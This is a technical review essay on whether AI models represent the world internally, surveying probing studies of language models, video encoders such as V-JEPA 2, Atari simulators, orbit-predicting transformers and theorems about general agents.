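In one of the hard problems, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves, and Lin moves it to a suitcase. Because the flower was on the chest, not inside it, Adu should see that it is gone as soon as he returns. Claude called this a "classic false belief task" and answered that Adu would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues suggest that models fail because they would have to picture the scene to notice the difference between "on" and "inside". If so, models may have more trouble working out what is visible in a room than what people believe. But Claude's remark also fits the critics' view that it recognised a familiar type of story and gave the usual answer. The test is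 small, and newer models may do better.

Answering questions about a story is also easier for models than influencing what someone believes. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026), models had to act so that someone else would end up with a particular belief. Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success were about six times lower when the belief had to be false. People also found false beliefs harder to bring about, so this difference doesn't by itself show a weakness specific to models.

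### The writer behind the text

Every text a person writes also depends on its writer, an agent it may never mention. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) proposes that a language model infers the beliefs and goals of a text's probable writer and uses them to predict what comes next. This would explain why training on text alone could produce representations of agents. A writer's false beliefs and hidden aims affect word choice, so a model that represented only the facts would predict a mistaken writer's text badly.

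Andreas supports the proposal with a survey of earlier findings, but stresses that the models of the time were unreliable and captured communication only in a narrow sense. The sentiment neuron fits his proposal because what it tracks can be understood as the reviewer's attitude, but it might equally be the tone of the text. If a happy customer's review quotes an angry neighbour at length, the writer's attitude is positive while the tone of the quoted text is negative. Only by representing the writer would a language model predict that the review ends with a recommendation.

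## Do video models represent motion and the order of events?

A video encoder can learn how things change from one frame to the next: how fast and in which direction something moves, which of two events happened first, and whether a clip is playing forwards or backwards. A model could represent any one of these without the others. The dates that probes recover from language models tell us little about how a video encoder represents time, because it isn't given dates.

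The most detailed evidence on motion comes from *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, in which Joseph and colleagues probed every layer of the video encoders V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAEv2. Probes can show where in the network information about motion becomes readable, whereas V-JEPA's surprise scores show only whether its predictions favour possible events over impossible ones.

### One third of the way through

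Joseph's team first trained linear probes to separate possible from impossible IntPhys clips. The clips come in pairs that diverge at a single frame, for example when a cube turns into a cone. Each probe received one layer's activations, averaged over all patches and time steps. In the early layers of V-JEPA 2, the probes were right about 50% of the time, which is chance. About a third of the way through the model, their accuracy jumped to between 85% and 95%. It peaked in the middle third and fell towards the output.

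The jump came at about the same relative depth for permanence, constant shape and continuity in all three sizes of V-JEPA 2. The largest VideoMAEv2 showed a similar change, but smaller versions did not show it reliably. Probes for detecting shuffled frames also jumped at this depth, but probes for counting objects, labelling photographs and naming actions did not. The change therefore seems to reflect information about how frames fit together over time, rather than a general improvement in the activations.

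*The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reproduces the result for V-JEPA 2 and reports a similar pattern in three video diffusion models, which remove noise step by step. Their middle layers best separated possible from impossible clips. At every noise level except zero, accuracy at the best layer was above 76%.

The exact depth may depend on the test. Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, probed several models at four depths on the harder IntPhys 2. They counted a scene as correct only if the probe rated both possible clips above both impossible ones, which random ratings would do for one scene in six. A nonlinear probe on V-JEPA 2 got 16% of scenes right a quarter of the way through the model and 54% at three quarters. Four depths are too few to locate a sudden jump, but the information was again weakest early in the model.

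### Speed before direction

To find out what kind of motion the network represents, Joseph and colleagues made clips of one ball rolling in a straight line, filmed from above. The 392 clips combine eight directions, seven speeds and seven starting positions. The starting position doesn't depend on the direction, so a probe can't use the starting position to predict the direction.

There are two natural ways to store a ball's velocity. One uses its horizontal and vertical parts, v_x and v_y, and the other uses its speed r and its direction θ. They are related by

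v_x = r cos θ  and  v_y = r sin θ

A ball that moves 3 pixels right and 4 pixels up per frame has a speed of 5 pixels per frame and a direction of about 53° above the horizontal. The horizontal and vertical velocities, v_x and v_y, contain the same information as the speed and direction, but each pair makes different quantities easy to read. For example, no weighted sum of v_x and v_y gives the speed. Balls moving left and right at speed 5 have v_x values of −5 and 5, respectively, which average to 0, the value for a ball at rest. Any weighted sum that gives 5 for both moving balls must therefore also give 5 for the resting one.

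Linear probes could read speed from the first layers of V-JEPA 2, but could read direction only from about a third of the way through the network. This is good evidence that the early layers do not just store horizontal and vertical velocity. The later layers are harder to interpret because these two velocity components become readable at the same depth as direction. With more than a thousand activations per patch, the network may represent motion both as speed and direction and as horizontal and vertical velocity.

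Speed may come first because it is easier to compute. Each V-JEPA 2 patch covers two successive frames, so even the first layer can measure how much a small part of the picture changes. Averaging these changes over the whole clip gives a rough measure of speed. The early layers also contain information about direction, but it is specific to particular parts of the frame. Probes trained on patches from one half of the frame worked on the other half only after the jump. From then on, a probe could read the ball's direction from individual patches across the frame.

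Acceleration was readable early too, and Joseph's team conclude that V-JEPA 2 does not derive it from velocity. Their acceleration clips can't establish this, because every ball starts at rest and accelerates at a constant rate a, so its average speed over a clip of length T is aT/2. A probe could therefore work out the acceleration from average speed alone. A fairer test would use balls with the same average speed but different accelerations.

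### Why direction is hard to change

Directions form a circle, since 359° is next to 1°. The researchers modelled the activation y of each neuron as

y = β₀ + β₁ cos θ + β₂ sin θ

and called the direction at which y is highest the neuron's preferred direction. In layer 8 of V-JEPA 2-Large, the preferred directions covered the full 360° in an orderly way, while in the first layer they did not. Speed doesn't wrap around, and no such circle appeared for it.

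Moving the activations around this circle hardly changed the direction that a probe decoded, so the researchers looked for other copies of the information. They trained a probe, removed the dimensions it used from the activations, trained another on the rest, and repeated this until the probes failed. Direction took up roughly 40 to 50 dimensions at the depth of the jump, and the difference between possible and impossible clips took up about 20.

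An invented example shows why small edits fail. Suppose 20 parts of the activations each store a ball's direction as (cos θ, sin θ), and a probe averages them. If the ball moves right, every part holds (1, 0). Changing one part to "up", which is (0, 1), makes the average (0.95, 0.05), which points only 3° above the horizontal. We would have to change ten parts just to reach 45°.

Joseph's team edited activations to make balls moving in all eight directions appear to move at 90°, then checked the result with a new probe trained on other clips. Without the edit, the decoded direction was 82.9° from the target on average. Editing the dimensions from one to five of the original probes left it more than 50° away, while editing those from 20 probes brought it within 11.9°. The paper also reports an error below 0.5° when the edit uses every probe, but the test with separate clips is more informative.

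The number of dimensions may still be too high. If a probe's dimension is off by, say, 10° from the right one, removing it leaves about 17% of the signal behind (sin 10° ≈ 0.17). The next probe might then pick up this remainder, and the researchers would count it as a new dimension. The edits also don't show that V-JEPA 2 uses direction of motion, because the researchers used a probe to measure the result. They would have to check whether the model's predictor predicts a different position for the ball after the edit.

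### Does the network judge possibility from motion?

Joseph and colleagues argue that the network does not detect impossible clips from the ball moving the wrong way, because direction and possibility occupy nearly separate subspaces. Only 7% to 13% of the possibility subspace lay within the direction subspace, about as much as expected for random subspaces of the same sizes. That expected overlap is k/d, where k is the number of dimensions in the direction subspace and d is the number of activations. In layer 8, the expected overlap was 136/1,024 = 13.3%, and the measured overlap was 12.9%.

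Their conclusion that the network does not reuse direction to distinguish possible events from impossible ones goes further than the evidence. The network could compare a ball's direction at successive moments, detect an impossible reversal, and store the result in activations that carry no information about direction. We would even expect this, since a reversal is just as impossible for a ball moving left as for one moving right.

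Their attention ablations are more informative. In the layers around the jump, they stopped patches from getting information from patches nearby in space, time or both. The table shows how well probes then performed on three tasks. One time step is two frames, and chance on the possibility task is 50%.

| Attention removed | Direction, R² | Possible or impossible | Labels for photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
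| None | 0.97 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
| Up to 7 patches away | 0.93 | 62.2% | 33.5% |
| Up to 3 time steps away | 0.83 | 51.9% | 30.3% |
| Both, up to 3 patches and 1 time step | 0.14 | 61.7% | 33.1% |
| Both, up to 13 patches and 6 time steps | below 0 | 50.8% | 11.2% |

Without attention to nearby time steps, probes could barely separate possible from impossible clips but could still read direction fairly well. The smaller of the two combined ablations nearly destroyed the direction signal but left possibility judgments above chance. These results are better evidence than the angles between subspaces that the model represents direction and possibility separately, although a nonlinear probe might have recovered more.

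Joseph's team infer that both tasks rely on attention heads that focus on nearby patches and moments. The steady results for photographs show that most of these ablations did not damage the network in general. But photographs contain no motion, so these results can't show whether nearby attention matters more than distant attention for tasks that involve time. The ablations are also large. Blocking attention up to three time steps away removes 44 of the 64 possible pairings of a clip's eight time steps. An equally large ablation of distant attention would be a useful control.

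### Does V-JEPA 2 work like a physics engine?

A physics engine is a program, such as those used in video games, that stores each object's position and velocity and updates them at every step. McMillen and Yilmaz's tracker for hidden blocks is a simple example. Some cognitive scientists think people predict motion with something similar, while others think people use rules of thumb. Joseph and colleagues list five things we should find in V-JEPA 2 if it worked like a physics engine, and argue that it has none of them.

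| A physics engine would | Finding in V-JEPA 2 | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| derive acceleration from velocity | Acceleration is readable as early as velocity | Weak, since average speed gives away the acceleration in these clips |
| store horizontal and vertical velocity | Speed is readable before direction | Good for early layers |
| reuse motion variables across tasks | Direction and possibility have nearly separate subspaces | Moderate, since one could still be computed from the other |
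| store each variable in a few dimensions | Direction takes up dozens | Good, though the number may be too high |
| keep motion in a separate slot for each object | Direction is readable from patches across the frame | Weak, since each clip has only one ball |

Only the finding about slots is direct evidence about whether the network keeps a separate record of each object. A record could hold speed and direction instead of horizontal and vertical velocity, and spread them over dozens of dimensions. The finding about reuse is indirect evidence, because a record of an object should be useful for more than one task.

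The network can spread the direction of a single ball over the whole frame without confusing it with anything else. If a red ball moved left and a blue ball moved right, the network would have to link each direction to the correct ball. The closest test of this used CLEVRER, a collection of simulated scenes with several moving objects, and a separate probe for each of 48 kinds of object. The probes improved at the usual depth, but their R² stayed below about 0.4, compared with 0.97 for the direction of the single ball. This suggests that which object moves which way is much harder to read, although most probes in the study received activations averaged over the whole frame, which makes objects hard to tell apart.

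Punzo and colleagues found that averaging a model's activations can hide much of the information in them. They tested pairs of nearly identical videos, one plausible and one implausible. A linear probe on the averaged activations of the original V-JEPA classified both videos correctly in 47.5% of pairs. A larger probe with its own attention, which received the activations without averaging, did so in 95.0%. The same kind of probe reached 91.9% on VideoMAE and 83.0% on LTX-Video, a diffusion model. On IntPhys 2, VideoMAE scored higher than V-JEPA, with 73.9% against 64.7%, so neither was consistently better. When the researchers trained the larger probes on random labels, scores fell to around chance or lower, which rules out memorisation. But like the large probe on FloWM, these probes may compute part of the answer themselves.

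### Can we steer judgments of plausibility?

Alam (2026), in *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, tried to change the judgments themselves, using a small VideoMAE with 12 layers. A linear probe on layer 5 estimates the probability that a clip is impossible as

P(impossible) = σ(w·f + b)

where f is the list of averaged activations and w holds the probe's weights. Alam added αw/‖w‖ to the activations, which means moving them a distance α in the direction the probe associates with impossible events. With α = 5, the probability rose to 1 for the test clips, and with α = −5 it fell to about 0.

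This had to happen. Substituting the edited activations into the formula gives

σ(w·f + b + α‖w‖)

so a large enough α will always produce the desired verdict, whatever the direction means to the network. Alam also reports that the vector had no effect when added in layers 6 to 11, and takes this to show that the judgment is located in the earlier layers. But the probe reads layer 5, and the network has already computed layer 5 by the time an edit in layer 6 takes place.

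One less trivial result is that edits in layers 0 to 4 carry through to layer 5 and change the probe's prediction there. To find out whether VideoMAE uses the information, we would have to test whether the edits change its reconstruction of hidden patches. Alam suggests turning the edited activations into video as a next step. This network may not be the best place to look, since probe accuracy barely rose between its first layer (69.8%) and layer 5 (70.1%).

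Larger models may also lack a single vector for "impossible". Hristov and colleagues compared how activations in the giant version of V-JEPA 2 shift when a clip's appearance changes and when its physics changes. In the later layers, changes in appearance shifted the activations in similar directions across different IntPhys 2 videos, but the shifts from possible to impossible events had much less in common. The model may therefore have no shared code for events such as a ball vanishing and a ball passing through a wall.

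### Order, duration and the direction of time

Suppose a video shows a glass falling off a table and then a door closing. A model represents the order of these events if it represents that the glass fell first. It represents duration if it represents how long the door took to close, and the direction of time if it represents that the clip is playing forwards. A broken glass reassembling itself reveals that a clip is reversed, but motion alone doesn't, because a reversed clip of a ball rolling left looks like a normal clip of a ball rolling right.

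Probes on V-JEPA 2 can detect shuffled frames, but this can be done without any of the three things above. It only requires checking that neighbouring frames fit together, which they also do in a reversed clip.

Kim, Kim and Choi (2026), in *V-JEPA-LM*, tested the direction of time separately. They made a reversed, a half-speed and a mirrored copy of each of 1,200 clips of everyday actions. They then used linear probes to distinguish the reversed and half-speed copies from the originals and, for the mirrored clips, leftward from rightward motion. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

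| Encoder | Forwards or backwards | Normal or half speed | Left or right |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2.1-Large | 80.8% | 81.2% | 98.8% |
| SigLIP | 65.3% | 73.5% | 97.4% |
| VideoMAE | 65.1% | 76.8% | 95.7% |
| ViCLIP | 56.9% | 70.3% | 97.5% |

SigLIP is an image encoder trained to match pictures with text, and it processes each frame separately. Reversing a clip therefore only reverses the order of its outputs, and the activations for a single frame don't indicate which way time is running. The probe can still reach 65.3% because it receives the frames in order. It might learn, for example, that a full glass usually comes before an empty one. This makes 65.3% a better baseline than 50% for judging what V-JEPA has computed about the direction of time. ViCLIP combines information across frames and still did worse, so attention over time is not enough by itself to beat this baseline. The scores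 for left and right are weak evidence that a model represents motion, because something that moves right usually starts on the left, so a probe can do well using only the first moment of the clip.

Kim and colleagues also measured whether reversal changes the activations in the same way in every clip. They put the reversed clip's activations back in the original order and took half the difference d between the two versions. The consistency of the change is

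κ = ‖average of d‖² / average of ‖d‖²

which is 1 if every clip shifts by the same vector and about 0.001 if the shifts are random. It was 0.037 for V-JEPA, 0.003 for VideoMAE and 0.001 for ViCLIP. V-JEPA therefore has a shared code for "backwards", but a faint one that accounts for only about 4% of the change. For speed, the ranking was different: κ was 0.080 for V-JEPA and 0.632 for VideoMAE, even though the probe read speed slightly better from V-JEPA.

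The researchers then attached a language model to V-JEPA to see whether the language model could use this information. After training on captions and ordinary questions, it answered questions about relative speed correctly 33.7% of the time, no better than guessing among three options. A probe on V-JEPA's activations got 86.7% of the same questions right. Training the language model to recognise reversed clips didn't help. It recognised them with 95.9% accuracy on new clips but still scored no better than chance on speed, so recognising the direction of time and comparing speeds are separate abilities, at least for the language model.

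The model's accuracy on speed rose to 92.8% after training on clips whose speed, order and other properties the researchers had altered. In a later version of this model, they removed eight dimensions related to speed from the visual input, and accuracy on one set of speed questions fell from 98.9% to 65.7%. When they removed eight random dimensions instead, accuracy was 97.2%. This is good evidence that another network can use V-JEPA's information about speed once that network's training requires it.

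Information about order is easier to provide, because the activations are labelled with their position in time. The altered clips improved answers to questions about order by about the same amount with V-JEPA (1.9 points) as with SigLIP (1.7 points). A language model can therefore answer such questions even when the encoder has learned nothing about time. Duration is largely untested here, because a half-speed copy also changes how fast things move. A direct test might use clips of a lamp that stays on for one second or for three, with nothing moving.

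Even judgments about physics may not depend on the order of frames. When Punzo and colleagues shuffled the frames of IntPhys 2 clips, their larger probe's score stayed at 60.8% on V-JEPA 2.1 but fell from 78.4% to 54.9% on V-JEPA 2. These figures are imprecise because the test had only 51 scenes, but some clips apparently contain signs that an event is impossible that are visible in any order.

### Can a distributed code be a category?

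Joseph and colleagues point out that the circular code for direction resembles one in the visual cortex of primates, where each neuron responds most strongly to one direction and many neurons together represent motion. People can think of things as moving, presumably with the help of a code like this, so spreading information over dozens of dimensions is no reason to deny that a network has a category of motion.

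It matters more whether a model represents direction the same way for different kinds of moving object. V-JEPA 2's representation of direction carries over between positions, since a probe trained on one half of the frame also works on the other half. But nobody in these studies trained a probe on the direction of rolling balls and tested it on hands or cars. The CLEVRER probes don't test this either, because each kind of object had its own probe.

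The code would also have to link each motion to the right object, and the evidence that it does is weaker. Researchers could test this with a video of a red ball moving left and a blue ball moving right. They could edit V-JEPA 2's activations so that a probe decodes the red ball's motion as rightward, then check where the model predicts both balls will be. If only the red ball's predicted path changes, the model represents motion as a property of objects, however many dimensions it uses. If both paths change, it represents only that something in the scene is moving left and something is moving right.

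## Do models represent the causes and laws of change?

When one billiard ball hits another, the laws of motion determine what happens next. Probes can read a rolling ball's direction from V-JEPA 2's activations, but this shows only that the network represents something about the present, not that its predictions match what happens next. Even a network that predicts correctly may rely on regularities that hold only for the cases it was trained on, while the laws also cover a heavier ball or a table of another shape. Someone who knows the laws can also work out what would have happened if the first ball had missed, which is much of what it takes to represent the collision as a cause.

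### Reading the state of an Atari game

*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) probed IRIS and DIAMOND, two learned simulators that predict the next frame of the Atari games Breakout and Pong. IRIS converts each frame into 16 tokens and predicts the next ones with a transformer, while DIAMOND generates frames by removing noise. The table gives the probes' R² for Breakout at the best layer. The true values come from the game's memory.

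| Probe | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Linear, IRIS | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Nonlinear, IRIS | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Linear, DIAMOND | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Nonlinear, DIAMOND | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

The results for the paddle and the score are not evidence about the simulators, because a probe on the raw pixels does equally well. The results for the ball are better evidence, but the pixel baseline is weak. Probes trained on shuffled labels also scored about −0.5, where a well-regularised probe would score about 0, so the penalty on large weights was probably too small and a better probe might get more from the pixels. In IRIS, the part that converts frames into tokens already gives an R² of 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, and the transformer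 that predicts the next frame hardly improves on this.

None of these quantities is a velocity. A ball in the middle of the screen may be moving up or down, so its position alone does not determine where it will be next. Zhang acknowledges that probing single frames may miss what the transformer represents about time.

To test whether IRIS uses the information, Zhang shifted its activations along the probes' directions. Larger shifts changed the predicted tokens more, with a correlation of about 0.97. But larger shifts in almost any direction would do that, and Zhang reports no comparison with random directions. The test also measured only how much the prediction changed, not whether the ball appeared where the edit should have put it. The edits to Othello-GPT's board were much stronger evidence, because the new predictions fitted the edited board.

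### Which information matters in a collision?

In *Event-Conditioned Diagnostics of Kinematic, Contact, and Object-Permanence Structure*, Liu and Chen (2026) trained small networks of three designs, three times each, to predict the next eight frames of two objects' motion from the previous eight. The objects moved freely, collided or went out of sight. The networks received positions and velocities instead of pixels, so they did not need to detect the objects first. Their errors were 30% to 73% as large as the errors from assuming that each object keeps its velocity.

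A probe on the activations identified the type of event perfectly in all nine networks. This is weak evidence, because the positions and velocities in the first eight frames may already indicate whether a collision is coming. Liu and Chen then removed the direction that a probe associated with contact and measured the error in the frames where the objects touched. The error rose in all nine networks, on average by more than twice as much as when they removed a matched random direction. Doing the same for hidden objects also raised the error in all nine, but removing a random direction raised it slightly more.

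These networks therefore depend on something specific to contact when they predict collisions, but the evidence that they have a specific code for hidden objects is mixed. Contact is relevant to cause because Spelke's account covers cause partly through objects that collide. Still, a network could use a contact signal only to predict that velocities are about to change, without representing which object pushed the other.

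### Step and encode, or encode and step

To find out whether a simulator's predictions follow the world, we can compare two routes to the same moment. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, call a simulator faithful if both routes give the same activations. Let f(s, a) be the real state that follows when an agent takes action a in state s. Let r(s) be the activations that the encoder computes from observing s, and let f̂ be the simulator's own rule for getting from one set of activations to the next. The requirement is

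f̂(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a)) for every state s and action a

On the left, the encoder encodes the starting state, and the simulator then advances that encoding by one step. On the right, the world advances by one step, and the encoder then encodes the result.

Suppose, for example, the state is a cart's position x and velocity v, and a push of size a changes it to (x + v, v + a). An encoder might store the position in different units, as (2x, v). The simulator's rule should then turn (p, q) into (p + 2q, q + a). If the cart starts at position 3 with velocity 1 and gets a push of 2, its state becomes (4, 3), which the encoder stores as (8, 3). Encoding the starting state first gives (6, 1), and applying the simulator's rule to that also gives (8, 3). The simulator is faithful even though it stores position in different units.

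If the encoder stores only position, a cart at 3 moving right at speed 1 has the same code as a cart at 3 moving left at speed 1. Their next positions are 4 and 2, so no rule can predict both correctly from a code that omits velocity.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also require that different states get different activations, so that an encoder cannot succeed by giving every state the same activations.

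They measure the first requirement by latent rollout consistency:

LRC(H) = R²(z_H, ẑ_H)

Here z_H stands for the activations computed from the real observations up to step H. The prediction ẑ_H comes from an H-step rollout that has the same starting point and uses the same actions, but receives no further observations. A score of 100% is perfect, and 0% is no better than always predicting the average.

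Probes cannot replace this score. In one demonstration, the researchers planned with an exact simulator and added noise to its steps. The state remained perfectly readable from the activations, but the consistency score and the reward fell. The score also collapsed when they kept the steps exact and added noise to the encoder, so a low score doesn't show whether the steps or the encoder is at fault.

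### High rewards from poor rollouts

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested three simulators on three simple tasks: swinging up a pendulum, swinging up a pole by moving the cart it stands on (CartPole), and moving a two-jointed arm to a target (Reacher). DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 learn each task from reward, alongside a controller that chooses actions. DreamerV3 also learns to reconstruct its observations. LeWM, the simulator from *LeWorldModel*, learns only to predict its own next activations, and a separate planner uses its rollouts to choose actions.

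Nonlinear probes read positions well from the activations. In most conditions the error was between 0% and 7% of that of a control probe trained on shuffled labels. For velocities it was between 3% and 22%, and considerably higher for simulators trained on pixels than for those given the true state. In CartPole, the pixel-based rollouts of all three simulators departed from the real trajectory within 30 steps, or 0.6 seconds of simulated time. (Another passage of the paper gives 0.3 seconds for the same number of steps.)

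The table shows some of the CartPole results. Two of the simulators in it received a single image and the true velocities, but they stopped receiving the velocities once the rollout began.

| Simulator and input | Consistency, 10 steps | Consistency, 30 steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, true state | 95.2% | 81.9% | 871 |
| TD-MPC2, true state | 97.4% | 83.4% | 878 |
| TD-MPC2, image and velocity | 79.5% | 5.0% | 865 |
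| LeWM, true state | 100.0% | 99.9% | 757 |
| LeWM, image and velocity | 99.3% | 94.4% | 195 |

TD-MPC2 earned almost the same reward from images as from the true state, although its rollout after 30 steps was barely better than predicting the average. Its controller receives a new observation at every step, so it can correct errors that would build up in a rollout. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also suggest that the controller might itself contain information about what happens next. LeWM did poorly at control even though its rollouts stayed accurate for 30 steps. Swinging up the pole takes longer than that, and its planner used only the rollouts.

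The comparison between simulators is not quite fair, because the researchers measured consistency on trajectories with random actions. LeWM had trained on such trajectories, while DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 had learned from their own attempts at the task. But this difference in training can't explain the whole drop for TD-MPC2, because the version that received the true state had also learned from its own attempts and still scored 83.4%.

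Missing velocities explain part of the problem. When TD-MPC2 received three images instead of one, its consistency after 10 steps was 29.6%. Adding the true velocities raised it to 80.8%. The velocities did not help DreamerV3, perhaps because of how the researchers fed them in.

Pixels also make the problem harder by presenting the state in an inconvenient form. To test this effect separately, the researchers gave LeWM the true state after passing it through layers that scramble the numbers without losing information. LeWM's planner still solved CartPole after one layer but failed after two. A network can therefore receive all the information it needs to predict the next state and still not learn the law that connects one state to the next.

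These worlds are small and deterministic. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider present their results as counterexamples to the idea that successful control implies an accurate model. They don't claim that every learned simulator has the same faults.

### What does a network learn next?

A simulator can be accurate on familiar trajectories without having learned a general law. Before Newton, Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' positions very well because he had discovered that their orbits are ellipses. Newton's law of gravitation explained the ellipses and also applied to things other than orbits. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network trained on orbits learns such a general law or only learns to predict orbits.

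The inductive-bias probe tests whether a network has learned a certain kind of state. We train the network further on a few examples of a new task. These examples don't determine the answers in other cases, so the way the network extrapolates shows which inputs it treats as alike. If it has learned that kind of state, it should treat inputs with the same state alike.

Take Othello. The researchers toss a coin for every board and label all the move sequences that lead to that board with the result. They train the network further on 100 labelled sequences and have it label others. Then they start again from the original network with new coin tosses, 100 times in all. Writing m(x) for the label the network gives to sequence x, they measure

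R-IB = probability that m(x) = m(x′), given that x and x′ lead to the same board
D-IB = 1 − probability that m(x) = m(x′), given that they lead to different boards

and rescale both so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A network that gave every sequence the same label would do perfectly on R-IB and fail on D-IB. Unlike an ordinary probe, this test does not depend on how the network encodes the board, so it would give the same result for "black and white" as for "mine and yours".

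A transformer trained on Othello moves predicted legal moves 99.9% of the time, but the training did not make it treat identical boards more alike. It scored 0.703 on R-IB, which measures that similarity, while the same network without the training scored 0.708. On D-IB, which measures how well a model distinguishes different boards, the trained network scored 0.624 and the untrained one 0.843. The trained network was also more likely to confuse two different boards if they allowed the same next moves. Vafa and colleagues conclude that it had learned enough about the board to work out legal moves, but did not use the board as a basis for new tasks.

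Coin tosses are a harsh test of whether a network distinguishes boards. A network that represents each square separately might reasonably give similar boards similar labels, which would lower its D-IB, though this wouldn't justify giving the same board different labels. On more natural tasks, training on moves helped a lot. A transformer trained on moves and then trained to judge whether there were more black or white discs was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one never trained on moves. So the network had learned something about the board that it could apply to other questions.

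### From orbits to forces

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It received the positions of the sun and up to ten planets at regular intervals and predicted their next positions. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999.

They then applied the inductive-bias probe, replacing the coin tosses with simple functions of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The network often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in similar states.

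In a more direct test, they trained the network further to predict the gravitational force on a planet, which according to Newton is

F = G·m₁·m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. They showed it 1% of the forces in our own solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They also trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of solar systems, then used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. For five samples of solar systems the program returned five different formulas, such as F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), and none of them resembled Newton's law. When the researchers gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple predictor that copies from the most similar known cases, the same search recovered the right law all five times.

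The predictor had an advantage, because the network couldn't work out a planet's mass from the positions when that mass hardly affects its orbit around a much heavier sun. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by including two known forces from each test system in the training data. The formula was also wrong when they used two bodies of similar mass. Their claim that the network applies a different law to each sample is less well supported, because a search for formulas that fit inaccurate predictions may return a different one each time, even if the network makes the same mistakes throughout.

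They also gave three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the positions in an orbit and 10 of 450 force values, and asked for the rest. Most answers were poor. The prompt did not say that the values were forces, so the task tested both whether the models could guess what the numbers meant and whether they could apply the law.

### Kepler or Newton?

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to choices in how Vafa's team set up the network. One is that the network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens. Neighbouring tokens start with unrelated random activations, so the network has to learn from its data that positions 3,500 and 3,501 are close together. Unless it learns these distances accurately, it has little chance of finding a law that depends on them. In the network that Vafa's team released, a linear probe recovered the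 coordinates from the tokens' activations with an R² of only about 0.86, and points on a circular orbit formed a fuzzy cloud.

Liu and colleagues therefore used a simpler world with one planet and a fixed sun, and gave a transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers. At first, small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding noise to the input positions during training largely fixed this. They then varied how many past positions the network received and probed it for two kinds of quantity.

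| Past positions | Force, R² | Shape of the ellipse, R² |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Given 100 positions, the network apparently fits an ellipse and continues along it. Two positions are too few to fit the curve, and Liu and colleagues conclude that the network then computes forces instead. Networks with long inputs made smaller errors, so the ellipse was the better basis for prediction.

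However, a probe may find the force in the second kind of network for a simple reason. For short time steps, a planet's acceleration is approximately

(next position − 2 × current position + previous position) / (time step)²

In this world the force is proportional to the acceleration. The network receives the current and previous positions and predicts the next one, so if its activations contain all three positions, weighted sums of them give both components of the force. The same method could therefore recover the force from any network that predicted accurately from two positions, including one that had memorised the right acceleration for each region of space.

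The reply shows that how a network receives its data strongly affects what it learns, and that Vafa's result does not establish a limit on transformers in general. But the reply does not show that the network applies Newton's law in new cases. Liu and colleagues did not repeat the inductive-bias test, and the sun's mass never varied. They only speculate that the network with short inputs would do better in unfamiliar situations. One could test this by giving a planet a sudden push in mid-orbit. The planet would leave its old ellipse, but Newton's law would still give the right path from its new velocity.

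### What must a capable agent contain?

Some researchers have tried to prove that an agent could not be good at enough tasks without a model of how its environment changes. *General agents contain world models* (2025), by Jonathan Richens and colleagues, proves a theorem of this kind. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) summarises the theorem as showing that an agent's environment can be approximately reconstructed by querying the agent, if it performs almost optimally on a wide range of goals.

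An agent's choices can reveal its probability estimates. Suppose a door sometimes sticks, and an agent can choose between two goals: that the door opens at least six times in ten attempts, or that it opens at most five times. If the agent nearly always picks the easier goal, it must in effect have an estimate of how often the door opens. We can find that estimate by raising or lowering the two numbers together until the agent switches goals.

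The original theorem assumes that the agent never chooses at random and observes the full state of its environment. Cifuentes proves a version that needs neither assumption and requires less general ability. Real agents may still not perform as well as the theorems require. TD-MPC2 earns a high reward on CartPole, but that is a single goal.

"Contain" also has a weak sense in the theorems. They show that the agent's choices determine a model, not that a simple function can read one from its activations. A table listing the best action for every goal and situation would also satisfy the theorems, but it would be no more of an internal world model than the table for tic-tac-toe.

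Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, extract a model from something more specific. Many agents learn a value Q(s, a, g), the future reward they can expect from taking action a in state s when they pursue goal g. These values depend on where the action leads:

Q(s, a, g) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · M(s′, g)

P is the probability that the next state is s′, and M is the reward for reaching s′ plus the discounted value of continuing from there. Agents normally learn Q from experience with P. Letcher and colleagues keep Q fixed and solve for P.

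The values for one goal may not be enough to work out the probabilities of an action's outcomes. Suppose an action leads to room A or room B, and both are equally far from the goal, with M = 0.9. Then Q = 0.9 whatever the probabilities are. For another goal that is closer to A, M might be 0.9 for A and 0.5 for B. If Q is 0.8, then 0.9p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.8, so the probability p of reaching A is 0.75. In a world with finitely many states and some randomness, the values determine every probability if the goals are varied enough, which requires at least as many goals as states. Without randomness, one goal is usually enough.

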